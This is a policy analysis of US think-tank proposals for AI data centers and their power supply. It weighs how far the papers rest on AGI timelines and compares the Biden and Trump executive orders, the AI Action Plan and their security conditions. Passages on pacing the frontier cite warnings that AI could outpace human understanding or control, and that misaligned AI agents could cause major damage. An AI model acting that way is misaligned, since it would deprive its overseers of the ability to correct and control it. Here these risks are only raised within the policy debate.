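Glickman and colleagues cited the semiconductor industry as a precedent. From Reagan to Clinton, presidents gave American chip makers subsidies, antitrust exemptions and favorable trade deals in the name of national security. Intel dominated the field, then stagnated, and in 2025 the government took a 10 percent stake to shore it up. The example shows that strategic support can protect a company from competition without keeping it competitive. Glickman and colleagues accepted that chips had proven strategic value when Reagan acted, and the example doesn't show that the original concern about Japan was made up.

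The critique fits CSIS's papers, which OpenAI helped fund and which set no security conditions on federal help. It fits the proposal for special compute zones less well, since Fist and Datta wanted companies to accept costly protections in return. The race framing has also hurt some companies. The AI Now Institute acknowledged that export controls on chips had closed large markets to Nvidia and angered Oracle. And a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. The Institute for Progress reports that China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025 alone.

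Glickman and colleagues called AGI the core justification for treating AI as a national priority but said that it "remains speculative." They cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of experts doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. The Institute for Progress later concluded, in August 2026, that rapid progress toward automating AI research had empirical support, though it was unsure how much this would speed up AI overall. If AGI is near, the case for treating AI as a national priority is stronger, but so is the case for placing conditions on government support, because that support would help a few companies gain far more power.

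### Time for safety

People who share Aschenbrenner's expectation of rapid progress can draw the opposite conclusion. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier." The letter doesn't mention data centers, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some opponents still grouped the signers with the movement against data centers.

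Two months later Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that one or two extra years of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training." His plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then seek agreed limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally seek cooperation with authoritarian governments, but none of these steps would limit construction.

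Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did target construction, with a March 2026 bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Sanders said AI would affect "our very survival as human beings" and that the sponsors wanted time to understand its risks. The bill also covers electricity costs, lost jobs and union labor, so people can support it without holding any view about AGI.

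As a safety measure, a moratorium on new data centers would be more useful against dangers several years away than against imminent ones. Amodei feared that misaligned AI agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, while a data center and its power supply can take years to build. A ban would leave today's clusters running, and companies are automating their research on them.

The Institute for Progress called broad bans on data centers "poorly-reasoned" and proposed a different way to pace AI. Officials would decide which kinds of automated research were too dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move its chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or making AI safer. The institute credits a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing with an eight-month lead over China, so more computing power would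 help by lengthening that lead and leaving more time for caution. But the employees' letter describes competition between companies as well as countries, and a longer lead over China would not stop American companies from racing one another.

Most opponents of a moratorium say the work would move abroad. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had a partial answer, since their bill would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. That could stop an American company from building in the Gulf instead. But companies can get around chip controls. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi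 K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it reached through a cloud service. Some work would probably move, and the bill's supporters would have to show that the controls could keep the amount small.

Some experts would prefer an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump rejected Amodei's version, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Any such agreement would depend on inspecting data centers. Inspectors might have to confirm, for example, that a cluster was running inference and not training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes work on making such a test possible. The Institute for Progress wants a government-industry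 consortium to build one fully verifiable data center as a trial.

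## How many of the papers argued from a short AGI timeline

Few think-tank blueprints relied on AGI to justify building. Aschenbrenner did, and critics at the AI Now Institute treated AGI as the main justification for favoring the AI industry. Of seven papers in which American policy institutes asked for federal help with AI data centers or their power, only SCSP's January 2025 memo used a dated forecast of AGI as a premise. Four others based their deadlines on growth in computing, chip supply or investment. The sample is too small and uneven to show how common belief in a short AGI timeline was in Washington.

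### The sample and the sorting rule

A paper qualified if an American policy institute published it between 2023 and 2025 and it recommended federal action on AI data centers or their electricity. The seven papers date from October 2024 to May 2025 and include Fist and Datta's two papers, RAND's power forecast, the CSIS study and the SCSP memo. CSIS split its argument between two companion papers, which count as one.

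The other two restate the case for special compute zones. Institute for Progress (2025) is the institute's response to a White House request for ideas on the AI Action Plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025) contains Fist's short version of the proposal.

This rule leaves out some well-known texts. Those by Aschenbrenner, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and companies such as OpenAI, Groq and Armada did not come from policy institutes. Berg and Ho analyzed a national project but did not recommend it. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) was written for a policy institute, but its six main recommendations concern export controls, foreign partnerships, overseas investment and international standards. It mentions American permitting delays mainly as a reason to work with allies such as Australia and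 the United Kingdom.

The papers fall into four groups:

- **Dated AGI forecast:** The author expects AGI by a certain time and uses that as a reason to act.
- **AGI in the background:** The author mentions AGI or something close to it, but the plan to build doesn't depend on it.
- **Trend-based deadline:** The author takes the date from growth in computing, chips or spending.
- **No deadline:** The author wants fast construction but gives no date.

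Searching for "AGI", "superintelligence", "human-level" and "transformative" helps sort the papers, but the results need reading in context. Neither of Fist and Datta's Institute for Progress papers uses any of the four terms. The closest is "superhuman", which describes how well AlphaZero plays board games. A simple word count would have put two other papers in the wrong group. The Institute for Progress response to the White House uses "human-level" for the abstract reasoning that the $1 million ARC Prize competition rewards, and "transformative" for using AI to prove that software has no bugs. The joint playbook has "transformative" in the title of a chapter on science funding.

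Fist's chapter for the Foundation for American Innovation book describes something like AGI without using the term in its argument. He wrote that "massive AI-driven workforces" could dominate cyberwarfare, run elaborate espionage and greatly speed up weapons design if people at the frontier of AI development turned out to be right. He didn't endorse their prediction, so the chapter belongs in the second group.

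### The count

| Paper | Quotation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| SCSP memo, January 2025 | "the next level of AGI is expected to be here this year" | Dated AGI forecast |
| Fist's chapter in the Foundation for American Innovation book, May 2025 | "Within a few years", AI could "reshape the economic and military balance" | AGI in the background |
| Institute for Progress, October 2024 | "five gigawatt clusters within five years" | Trend-based deadline |
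| Institute for Progress playbook, early 2025 | "more than 130 GW over the next five years" | Trend-based deadline |
| RAND forecast, January 2025 | "Under Exponential Growth" (from the title) | Trend-based deadline |
| CSIS study, March 2025 | AI "will require" 84 gigawatts by 2030 | Trend-based deadline |
| Institute for Progress response to the White House, 2025 | "a new age of scientific discovery and economic growth is within reach" | No deadline |

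One paper used a dated AGI forecast, one treated AGI as background, four based their deadlines on trends, and one had no deadline. RAND's place in the table is based on its forecasting method and its newsletter, neither of which involves AGI.

The result applies only to these seven papers, not the whole field. The sample has nothing from the Federation of American Scientists, the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Heritage Foundation or the R Street Institute, all of which work on technology or energy policy. It also leaves out a 2024 paper by Thomas Hochman of the Foundation for American Innovation on regulatory barriers to powering data centers, although Fist's chapter lists it as further reading.

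The seven papers are also not independent, because the Institute for Progress published or co-published four of them, and three of those four repeat the proposal for special compute zones. Counting institutes instead of papers reduces this problem. SCSP argued from a dated AGI forecast, while RAND, CSIS and the Institute for Progress did not.

The result also depends on the exclusion of Aschenbrenner and the Commission. Adding them would make nine papers, with two dated AGI forecasts. The Commission would need its own group because it made AGI the goal of its program but gave no date. On the broadest reading, AGI or something like it would have some role in four of the nine. AGI was therefore more prominent in the wider debate than in the think-tank papers alone.

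### Striking out the AGI claim

A mention of AGI matters only if the paper's recommendations depend on it. One way to test this is to remove the claim and check which recommendations still follow.

Most of the plan in SCSP's memo depends on the expectation that AGI is close. Without it, the government has little reason to build an AGI cluster on a military base under a general's command, or to prepare options against rivals' AGI systems. The national infrastructure bank could survive in some form, because China's much larger electricity output, which SCSP also cited, is a reason to finance American power plants whatever happens with AGI.

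The Commission's recommendation for a program to acquire AGI depends on AGI being achievable, but not on it arriving soon. Congress could fund such a program even if it expected the work to take twenty years.

Most of the plan in Fist's chapter of the Foundation for American Innovation book does not depend on a short AGI timeline. In an appendix, he compared the plan with Biden's January 2025 order and gave a reason for each measure. He wanted a czar to resolve problems quickly, priority orders because transformer and turbine manufacturers had filled their order books for years, and gas because nothing else could supply gigawatts of firm power within two years. None of these reasons depends on how capable AI becomes.

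The argument for stronger security does depend partly on a short timeline. The chapter says Biden's order set modest requirements, enough to stop well-organized criminals, and justifies them by the market failure that discourages companies from protecting their models. Fist also wanted protection against routine operations by top state-backed hackers, and he defended that with the claim about what AI might do "within a few years". The stronger requirement has less support without that claim, but it still has some because states already steal commercial technology.

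Fist and Datta's October 2024 paper for the Institute for Progress contains no AGI claim to remove. The premise doing the equivalent work is that training computation will keep growing fivefold a year. Suppose it grows 2.5-fold instead:

1. At fivefold growth, training computation rises 3,125-fold in five years. At 2.5-fold, it rises about 98-fold.
2. Longer training runs and better use of chips could cover a factor of 11, by Fist and Datta's upper estimate.
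3. Chips that improve 1.5-fold a year would cover another factor of 7.6.
4. The developer would therefore need about 37 times as many chips at fivefold growth, but only about 1.2 times as many at 2.5-fold growth.

The calculation treats the improvement in computation per dollar as an improvement in each chip, and no developer could achieve the whole saving in step 2. It still shows that if growth fell to half its usual rate, most of the case for much larger clusters would disappear, even if AGI arrived on Aschenbrenner's schedule by another route, such as better algorithms.

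The Institute for Progress response to the White House makes no AGI claim and sets no deadline for the zones. It argues from American leadership, the risk of theft and the market failure in security, and refers to technologies that would matter "if developed". All its recommendations hold without a short AGI timeline, but officials can't tell from the response alone when the clusters must open. That date affects what they should finance, since a cluster due in 2028 needs gas turbines, while one due in 2035 could use new reactors.

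The removal test shows whether a paper's argument depends on a short AGI timeline, but not whether its author expects one. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 can write a paper that doesn't depend on it, perhaps to persuade officials who doubt AGI.

### Did the Institute for Progress imply a timeline?

That possibility matters most for the Institute for Progress, because readers connected its series with AGI although Fist and Datta never used the term. One reason for suspicion is that the October paper is about what it would take to build 5-gigawatt clusters within five years, which is also the length of a short AGI timeline.

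But someone with no view on AGI would probably also have chosen a date near 2030 from the sources Fist and Datta used. The reported Microsoft and OpenAI supercomputer was due in 2028, TSMC had forecast demand for AI chips through 2029, and most of the large technology companies had promised to cut their net emissions to zero by 2030.

In the foreword to the joint Foundation for American Innovation book, Kelvin Yu argued that American industry must be able to rebuild the navy in time for a possible crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in the same year, but Yu's urgency came from military planning and China's industrial growth.

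Fist and Datta's choice of power sources suggests that they planned for the longer term. In their Institute for Progress playbook, they counted the long payback time of gas plants as a serious risk and cited projections that most new plants would face that risk by the early 2030s.

The main example in the proposal for early loan payments was a small modular reactor. The earlier Institute for Progress paper had noted that only Russia and China had such reactors running by 2024, and that their first projects took 11 and 9 years. The playbook added that America had no factories able to forge large reactor parts. Someone confident that AGI would arrive by 2028 would have little reason to use one of five presidential actions on such projects, though a more cautious person might still do so as insurance in case AGI came late.

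The language is harder to interpret. Fist and Datta wrote repeatedly about protecting "breakthrough" AI systems, which could mean AGI. But they also used the word for new energy technology in the same Institute for Progress playbook, and Egan wrote about "breakthrough" AI capabilities in a paper that reasons from current trends. Fist and Datta's claim that AI under development could "re-shape the global balance of power" is better evidence. Such AI would go well beyond ordinary commercial software, but they gave no date, and AI could affect military power without matching people at most intellectual work.

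The best reason to think that Fist and Datta expected something like AGI is that they wanted AI developers to have security that could withstand attacks by states. Few governments ask private companies to defend commercial products against the most capable intelligence services. Yet in their October 2024 Institute for Progress paper, they argue that states will try to steal the most powerful models if those models become national security assets. They also cite evidence that the threat already existed. OpenAI had reported that month that a Chinese group had sent deceptive emails to its employees to try to steal data. The National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft had all lost sensitive material despite having much stronger defenses than most AI developers.

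These incidents show that AI companies are already targets, but not that today's models are valuable enough to justify this level of protection. To justify it, Fist and Datta needed to believe that models trained in the new clusters would be much more useful to a foreign military. That belief is weaker than a forecast of AGI, but it is still a prediction about what AI will be able to do within the working life of the clusters.

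### The August 2026 report

In August 2026 the institute's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) dealt openly with very rapid AI progress. It identified three claims in the July letter from AI company employees: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the ability to pace it would be a good response.

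They defined full automation as AI systems running the whole research process. By most definitions this falls short of AGI, since a system could design and train better models without being able to do most other intellectual work. But it might lead to AGI quickly if each generation of models helped build the next.

Fist and colleagues divided the evidence for the first claim between engineering and research judgment:

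- **Engineering:** The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's models also beat people at speeding up AI training when both had the same amount of time.
- **Research judgment:** On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had similar time. This evidence is weaker, because the company was testing its own models against only two people.

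The research group METR extrapolated from trends to estimate that AI would automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. OpenAI wanted an automated researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successors by itself. The OpenAI and Anthropic dates fall within five years of Fist and Datta's 2024 paper, but METR's does not.

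Fist and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that its newest models had moved above the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. Automated researchers might run short of computing power or find each new discovery harder than the last. Skills that AI learns on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

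The 2026 report may supply reasoning that Fist left out of the earlier papers. He led the report and wrote or co-wrote three of those papers, and the change in the argument for building supports this reading. In 2024, he and Datta wanted clusters in America so that the country could earn more from AI, oversee its development and protect it from theft. In 2026, Fist and colleagues presented electricity and data centers as ways to extend the American lead and so gain time for caution, a reason that, unlike the earlier ones, depends on rapid progress.

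The report is weak evidence of what Fist believed in 2024, because most of the sources it cited were new and could have changed his mind. METR published its measurements and forecast in 2026, and the employees' letter appeared only a month before the report. Even in 2026, Fist and his colleagues described substantial uncertainty and did not commit to a date.

They also came close to applying the removal test to themselves. One of their five criteria for a good policy was that it should cost little or bring clear benefits "even if automated AI R&D and its attendant risks prove unlikely". Their case for more electricity meets this standard:

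- They cited an EPRI projection that data centers would use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent in 2024.
- They asked Congress to speed up grid connections and permits, and to make it harder for one state to block a power line that serves several.
- They estimated that large cloud companies could put $15 billion to $25 billion over five years into the proposed Grid Infrastructure Fund.

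A growing economy could use all of this without automated AI research. But authors who apply such a criterion will avoid basing a recommendation on a disputed forecast, even one they accept. If Fist and Datta already worked this way in 2024, we can infer little about their private expectations from the absence of AGI in their papers.

### What trends alone can support

The papers don't need a hidden AGI timeline to make their case. As with the RAND and CSIS forecasts, steady growth and slow construction are reason enough to start early. This argument supports the size and location of the clusters and much of the permitting reform, though the 5-gigawatt figure has its own problems.

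To justify using emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, Fist and Datta had to show that AI data centers matter to national defense. In their Institute for Progress playbook, they cited a 1991 military logistics program that saved enough within four years to cover the cost of 30 years of Pentagon AI research. They also cited Defense Llama, an existing Meta model adapted for military planning, and OpenAI's partnership with the weapons company Anduril.

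These examples show that AI is useful to the military, but none of them needed a 5-gigawatt cluster. To justify going from Defense Llama to a cluster 50 times larger than any then running, one has to expect much larger models to be much more important to defense. More computation will probably produce better models, but that doesn't show they will matter enough to put a data center's turbines ahead of a utility's. That step is easy for someone who expects AGI soon, but someone who expects steady improvement needs a separate argument about which military tasks the larger models would perform.

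A government can justify preparing for theft without believing that AGI is likely. Fist and colleagues cited RAND's estimate that a prototype data center built to withstand top state hackers would cost $37 million to $50 million, and an enterprise-scale version $277 million to $345 million. These facilities would run models rather than train them, and would be far smaller than a 5-gigawatt cluster. Even a modest chance that future models become military assets could justify building a prototype, because it would cost so little compared with the clusters.

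## Which recommendations entered federal policy

The Institute for Progress proposals that relied most on claims about future AI capabilities were emergency powers under the Defense Production Act and security strong enough to stop foreign states. Trump's July 2025 order on data centers includes neither, although it contains much of what the think tanks wanted on permits, federal land and natural gas. Biden's January 2025 order had offered land at a handful of sites with extensive conditions, including security measures. Trump revoked it and offered help to many more projects, with almost no conditions.

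### Biden's order: a few sites, many conditions

Biden's order focused on "frontier AI data centers", which it defined as those that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art, either in performance or in the computation used to train it. The definition sets no minimum in megawatts or chips, so the standard rises as models improve. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, a data center opening at the end of 2027 would have to handle about 125 times the computation used to train a leading model at the end of 2024.

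The Defense and Energy departments would lease the land. Biden gave them and the Interior Department this schedule:

- **February 28, 2025:** The Defense and Energy departments each identify at least three sites, if possible.
- **March 15:** The Interior Department identifies land for clean power plants and, if possible, designates at least five zones for geothermal energy.
- **March 31:** The departments open a competition for the leases, which closes within 30 days.
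- **June 30:** They announce the winners.
- **End of 2025:** Agencies finish the permits needed for construction.
- **January 1, 2026:** Companies start building.
- **December 31, 2027:** The sites run at full capacity.

The leases were to include target dates for construction and operation, which depended on companies meeting all legal requirements. The schedule was ambitious because the winners would have had six months to get their permits, while a full environmental impact statement usually takes years. Biden hoped to save time by having the Defense Department study the general environmental effects of AI data centers once, at about the time the bidding closed. Reviews of individual sites could then build on that study and use any categorical exclusions that applied.

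Companies would pay almost all costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, market-rate rent and the eventual removal of the buildings. They would also have to develop plans for offering spare computing power to startups, and buy, or plan to buy, some of their advanced chips from American factories. The departments would judge bids on 16 criteria, among them wages, water use and effects on neighbors' electricity bills.

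The most disputed lease term required a company to obtain enough new clean generation to meet the data center's planned needs hour by hour, from plants that could deliver power to the site. This is much stricter than annual matching, which would let a company burn gas at night and offset it with surplus solar power during the day. A data center that draws a constant gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Supplying that from eight hours of sunshine would take 3 gigawatts of solar output and 16 gigawatt-hours of storage, before any losses.

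Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. Fist and Datta thought carbon capture faced much the same shortage of workers and suppliers as new reactors.

Under Biden's order, the departments were to favor sites near planned power plants that had a signed agreement to connect to the grid but had no buyer and had not started construction. Such projects had passed the stage where many others get stuck. The departments would also look for fossil-fuel plants where a new clean generator could share the existing grid connection. Both approaches were plausible ways to find clean power quickly, but the order gives no estimate of how much power either would provide near a suitable site.

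Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, said the measures would speed up the move to clean energy without imposing new costs on families. The Institute for Progress objected that the order's clean-energy rule put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage. The institute somewhat overstated the rule's reach in writing that the order required AI data centers to use only clean energy. The order stated that as a general principle, but its binding terms applied to leases of federal land, so a company that wanted gas could still build on private land. The rule therefore did more to make federal sites unattractive than to keep gas out of the industry.

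### Trump's order: easier permits for most large projects

Trump's order covers any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The minimum for a special compute zone is 50 times higher, at 5 gigawatts.

A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four departments designates it. Data centers covered by the order will nearly always pass the demand test. They will also cost far more than $500 million, since at the playbook's capital cost of about $45,000 for each H100, that sum pays for only about 11,000 chips, which need less than 20 megawatts. The spending test therefore matters mainly for suppliers, because the order also covers power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and factories that make chips, transformers or other equipment for data centers.

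Most of the order is about permits:

- Agencies had 10 days to list their existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality would then coordinate new ones.
- The Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, which coordinates reviews of large infrastructure projects, could publish schedules for expedited review and move eligible projects into its full program, known as FAST-41.
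- The Environmental Protection Agency would change rules on air, water, toxic substances and polluted land to speed up permits, on private as well as federal land.
- Wildlife officials would assess the effects of common construction work on endangered species for the next ten years at once, so that they would not have to start again for each project.
- The Army would decide within 180 days whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for work that affects rivers and wetlands.

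New categorical exclusions are probably less powerful than they sound, because it would be hard to claim that a gigawatt data center with its own gas plant has no significant effect on the environment. Exclusions better fit parts of a project, such as a lease, a site survey or a fiber-optic cable, and are routine for those parts. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 99.5 percent of federal highway projects used one in fiscal 2022.

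Trump's presumption that federal help worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger environmental review could matter more. If a company sought a $400 million federal loan for a $1 billion reactor, the Energy Department could presume that the loan needs no review and start paying it out before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finishes its own work. The presumption goes further than the exclusion for early payments that Datta wanted, but it is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The environmental law sets no 50 percent line, and a court could find that a lender who closely supervises a project has enough control over it to require a review.

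The order's sections on land and finance are looser. The Interior and Energy departments would offer sites after consulting industry, and the Defense Department could lease land on its bases when its secretary thought it desirable. The Environmental Protection Agency would identify polluted sites that companies could reuse. Trump set no minimum number of sites and no date for opening them. He also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy power or other output, but he gave no amount.

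The order names gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and "any other dispatchable baseload" energy source, meaning plants that can run whenever operators need them. It doesn't mention wind or solar, but the list isn't exhaustive, so they aren't excluded. The list is still narrower than the "all of the above" strategy that the Institute for Progress recommended to the White House in 2025. The institute had included areas with steady sunlight among the possible locations for special compute zones.

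A single sentence in the order revoked Biden's.

### The AI Action Plan

On the same day, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, a broader document with chapters on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. A summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, described the plan's goals as nonbinding. Agencies need orders, rules or budgets to carry them out, and the permitting order immediately supplied some of that authority.

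The infrastructure chapter, which Chiang transcribed on a personal website, repeats most of the order's steps on exclusions, federal land and pollution rules, and adds several ideas about the electricity grid. The administration wanted to stop the "premature decommissioning" of important power plants, use backup generators at peak demand and get more electricity through existing lines. It would also look for ways to have large users cut consumption when the grid was under strain, and connect reliable power plants as fast as possible. These ideas match all four priorities in RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, but the plan mostly proposes to explore them and sets no targets.

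The plan justifies these measures by claiming that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. The claim is wrong for total generating capacity, which CSIS found had grown since 2010. CSIS's narrower finding about capacity available at peak demand supports the same policy and is easier to defend.

The administration's plan lists Title III of the Defense Production Act among several ways to pay for new manufacturing technology. The passage discusses drones and robots but doesn't mention turbines or transformers.

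### What matched and what did not

The table compares the main proposals with the two orders and the Action Plan. A proposal counts as adopted if the July documents include it largely as proposed, and as partly adopted if they include a narrower version or pursue the same aim by other means. It counts as not adopted if none of the documents includes it, and as reversed if Biden's order included a version that Trump removed. The ratings cover policy as written in July 2025, not how well agencies carried it out. A match doesn't show that officials got the idea from a think tank.

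| Proposal | January 2025 order | July 2025 order | Action Plan and later steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special compute zones of at least 5 GW | At least six federal sites, with no minimum size | Any AI data center over 100 MW | No zones | Not adopted |
| AI data center czar | Dedicated permit staff in each agency | Several departments share the work | Agencies share the work | Not adopted |
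| Review of federal land | Sites due by February 28, 2025 | Three departments offer sites, with no dates | Agencies with large holdings look for sites | Adopted |
| Defense Production Act priority for turbines and transformers | Possible federal purchases of transformers | Faster permits for equipment factories | March 2026 order under the Act restarted an oil pipeline | Not adopted |
| Defense Production Act finance | Agencies check which loans could help | Loans and grants, without naming the Act | Title III for manufacturing technology | Partly adopted |
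| Categorical exclusions | New ones proposed within 120 days | Existing ones listed in 10 days, new ones to follow | New exclusions, shared between agencies | Adopted |
| Permission to use gas | Only with 90 percent carbon capture | Gas pipelines and turbines qualify for help | Priority for reliable power plants | Adopted |
| Reuse of old coal sites | Clean generators at existing grid connections | Polluted sites and coal equipment qualify for help | Existing plants stay open longer | Partly adopted |
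| Security conditions | Required in leases | None | Voluntary cooperation; standards for government data centers | Reversed |
| RAND: simpler permits for power and data centers | Faster permits, mainly for federal sites | Faster permits nationwide | Lighter environmental rules | Adopted |
| CSIS: emergency powers for permits and power lines | Possible federal corridors for lines near the sites | Faster permits, but no emergency powers | Upgrades to existing lines | Partly adopted |
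| CSIS: nuclear computation hubs | List of up to ten sites for reactors by 2035 | Nuclear equipment qualifies for help | General support for nuclear power | Not adopted |

Trump adopted the proposals that removed obstacles for companies or gave them access to land. He left out those that would have required the government to direct the buildout more closely, by choosing regions, appointing one person to run the project, changing which customers manufacturers served first or buying the output of new reactors. CSIS also wanted to let companies run private grids without federal oversight, but neither order provides for that.

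Fist and Datta wanted a czar with experience in energy who would coordinate land, permits and security for data centers. The July order instead divides that work among the Commerce, Interior, Energy and Defense departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and two White House offices. David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and one of three officials who signed the Action Plan, would count as the czar under a broader definition that included any senior official working on AI.

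Whether the recommendation to reuse coal sites entered federal policy depends on what "reuse" means. Fist and Datta wanted new energy projects at old plants and also considered keeping some plants open longer. Biden's policy was to put clean generators at the plants' grid connections, while Trump's favors keeping the plants running. All of these approaches use the grid connections, but their emissions differ greatly.

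Fist and Datta were only half right when they wrote that Biden's order had no tools to resolve supply shortages, especially of gas turbines. It had nothing on turbines, but it had a plan for transformers. The Energy Department would meet manufacturers, publish yearly forecasts of supply and demand, and consider buying transformers and reselling them later. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would have moved data centers ahead of other customers immediately. Government purchases work more slowly, but they give manufacturers a reason to add production lines, which can shorten the wait for everyone. Trump's order replaced this plan with faster permits for the factories, which helps only if permits are what stops manufacturers from expanding.

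The Sable Offshore case shows that the administration was willing to use the Act for energy, but that use is much closer to Fist and Datta's argument about overriding state law than to their request for turbines.

Trump's July order also dropped Biden's protections for other electricity customers and doesn't mention their bills. Biden had required companies on federal sites to pay for the grid work they caused, and had asked the Energy Department to report on how data centers would affect prices. CSIS shared Biden's concern about household bills, though it wanted federal money to cover some of the costs. In March 2026, about eight months after removing the protections, Trump restored a weaker form of them by asking technology companies to commit voluntarily to supplying their own power.

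### How the security conditions disappeared

Biden's order made security part of the competition as well as the lease. Bidders had to describe how they would protect the site, including who would have access to it, and the departments would take those plans into account in choosing winners. A company that won a lease then had four main duties:

- It had to protect its buildings, equipment, data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards, in consultation with defense and intelligence officials.
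- It had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to cooperate on research and on testing models developed or run at the site for risks to national security.
- It had to report who had invested in the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security concern.
- It had to help the government use AI for defense and intelligence, and offer its models for that purpose on terms no worse than market rates.

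Biden also gave the Defense Department a year to write rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to apply the same requirements to its own sites as far as the law allowed.

The Institute for Progress judged these measures too weak to stop China's best hackers, though its own list of standards differed from Biden's less than that suggests. Biden's hardware rules had to follow the strictest level of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, and the institute's playbook includes the same level among its seven standards. Both also accepted that existing standards weren't enough. The institute went further mainly in wanting government hackers to test the data centers, government agencies to screen staff, and intelligence officers to help track equipment shipments. Biden went further on testing the models,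 which the playbook didn't make a condition of federal help.

The timing was a more serious weakness. Companies were supposed to start building on January 1, 2026, but the hardware rules weren't due until January 14. A company would have signed its lease and finished its design before knowing all of them, and changing a half-built data center can be expensive.

Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to write the hardware rules, on July 23, 2025, almost six months before the rules were due. Most of the other security duties would have taken effect only through leases.

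His own order contains a few phrases that officials could use to restore security requirements. It told agencies to look for ways to finance projects "consistent with the protection of national security", and it lets the Defense Department lease land on its bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping a base and its people safe, not keeping hackers out of a model. An official could still write model security into a lease, though the order doesn't require it.

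The Action Plan keeps more, though in a different form. One item would keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI data centers and the energy and telecommunications systems that support them. That guards against sabotage and hidden access through equipment, but it would do little against a hacker who steals an employee's password. Another item would have defense, homeland security and commerce officials help leading developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal staff. This resembles the help the institute wanted from the government, but without the obligation that was supposed to come with it.

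The plan's strongest language on security covers data centers that run models for the military and intelligence agencies, which "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Defense and intelligence officials and NIST would write new technical standards for these data centers. The Institute for Progress had asked the Defense Department to go further and build a pilot cluster at SL4, a level that in its view no AI training data center had reached. The new standards could eventually help private companies too, by showing what strong protection requires in practice. But until the standards are compulsory, companies don't have to apply them to the clusters where they train their most valuable models.

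#### The argument for conditions

The July documents don't answer Fist and Datta's argument about market failure. Voluntary cooperation can give companies better information about threats, but it doesn't change their incentives, and a developer that spends months on security still falls behind one that doesn't.

The government already attaches security conditions to other infrastructure money. Under the 2009 program to modernize the electricity grid, every grant recipient had to carry out a cybersecurity plan. The Institute for Progress also cited federal grid-resilience grants, which call for projects to follow recognized cybersecurity standards. These examples show that such conditions are normal, but they are weaker evidence that the conditions would work for AI infrastructure, because grid companies could follow existing standards, while nobody had yet shown how to run a training cluster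 at SL4.

The case for attaching conditions to federal support also became stronger when Trump offered that support to almost any AI data center over 100 megawatts. Biden's terms would have bound companies at perhaps half a dozen sites, so conditions on Trump's support could have reached much more of the industry. They would have been easier to attach to leases and loans, whose terms an agency can negotiate, than to water permits, which officials generally have to decide on the grounds set out in the water law. Those grounds don't include a company's computer security.

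#### The argument against conditions

Opponents can point out that conditions bind only companies that want federal help, so the strictest terms are the most likely to drive companies away. Biden's order increased that risk by putting security requirements in the same lease as requirements for clean power, American chips and computing for startups. A company that couldn't find clean power for every hour of the day would have gone elsewhere and escaped the security rules as well. Someone who cared mostly about theft would therefore have had good reason to want the clean-power rule removed, and the institute took that position when it asked Trump to allow gas and strengthen security. Trump allowed gas but dropped the security terms.

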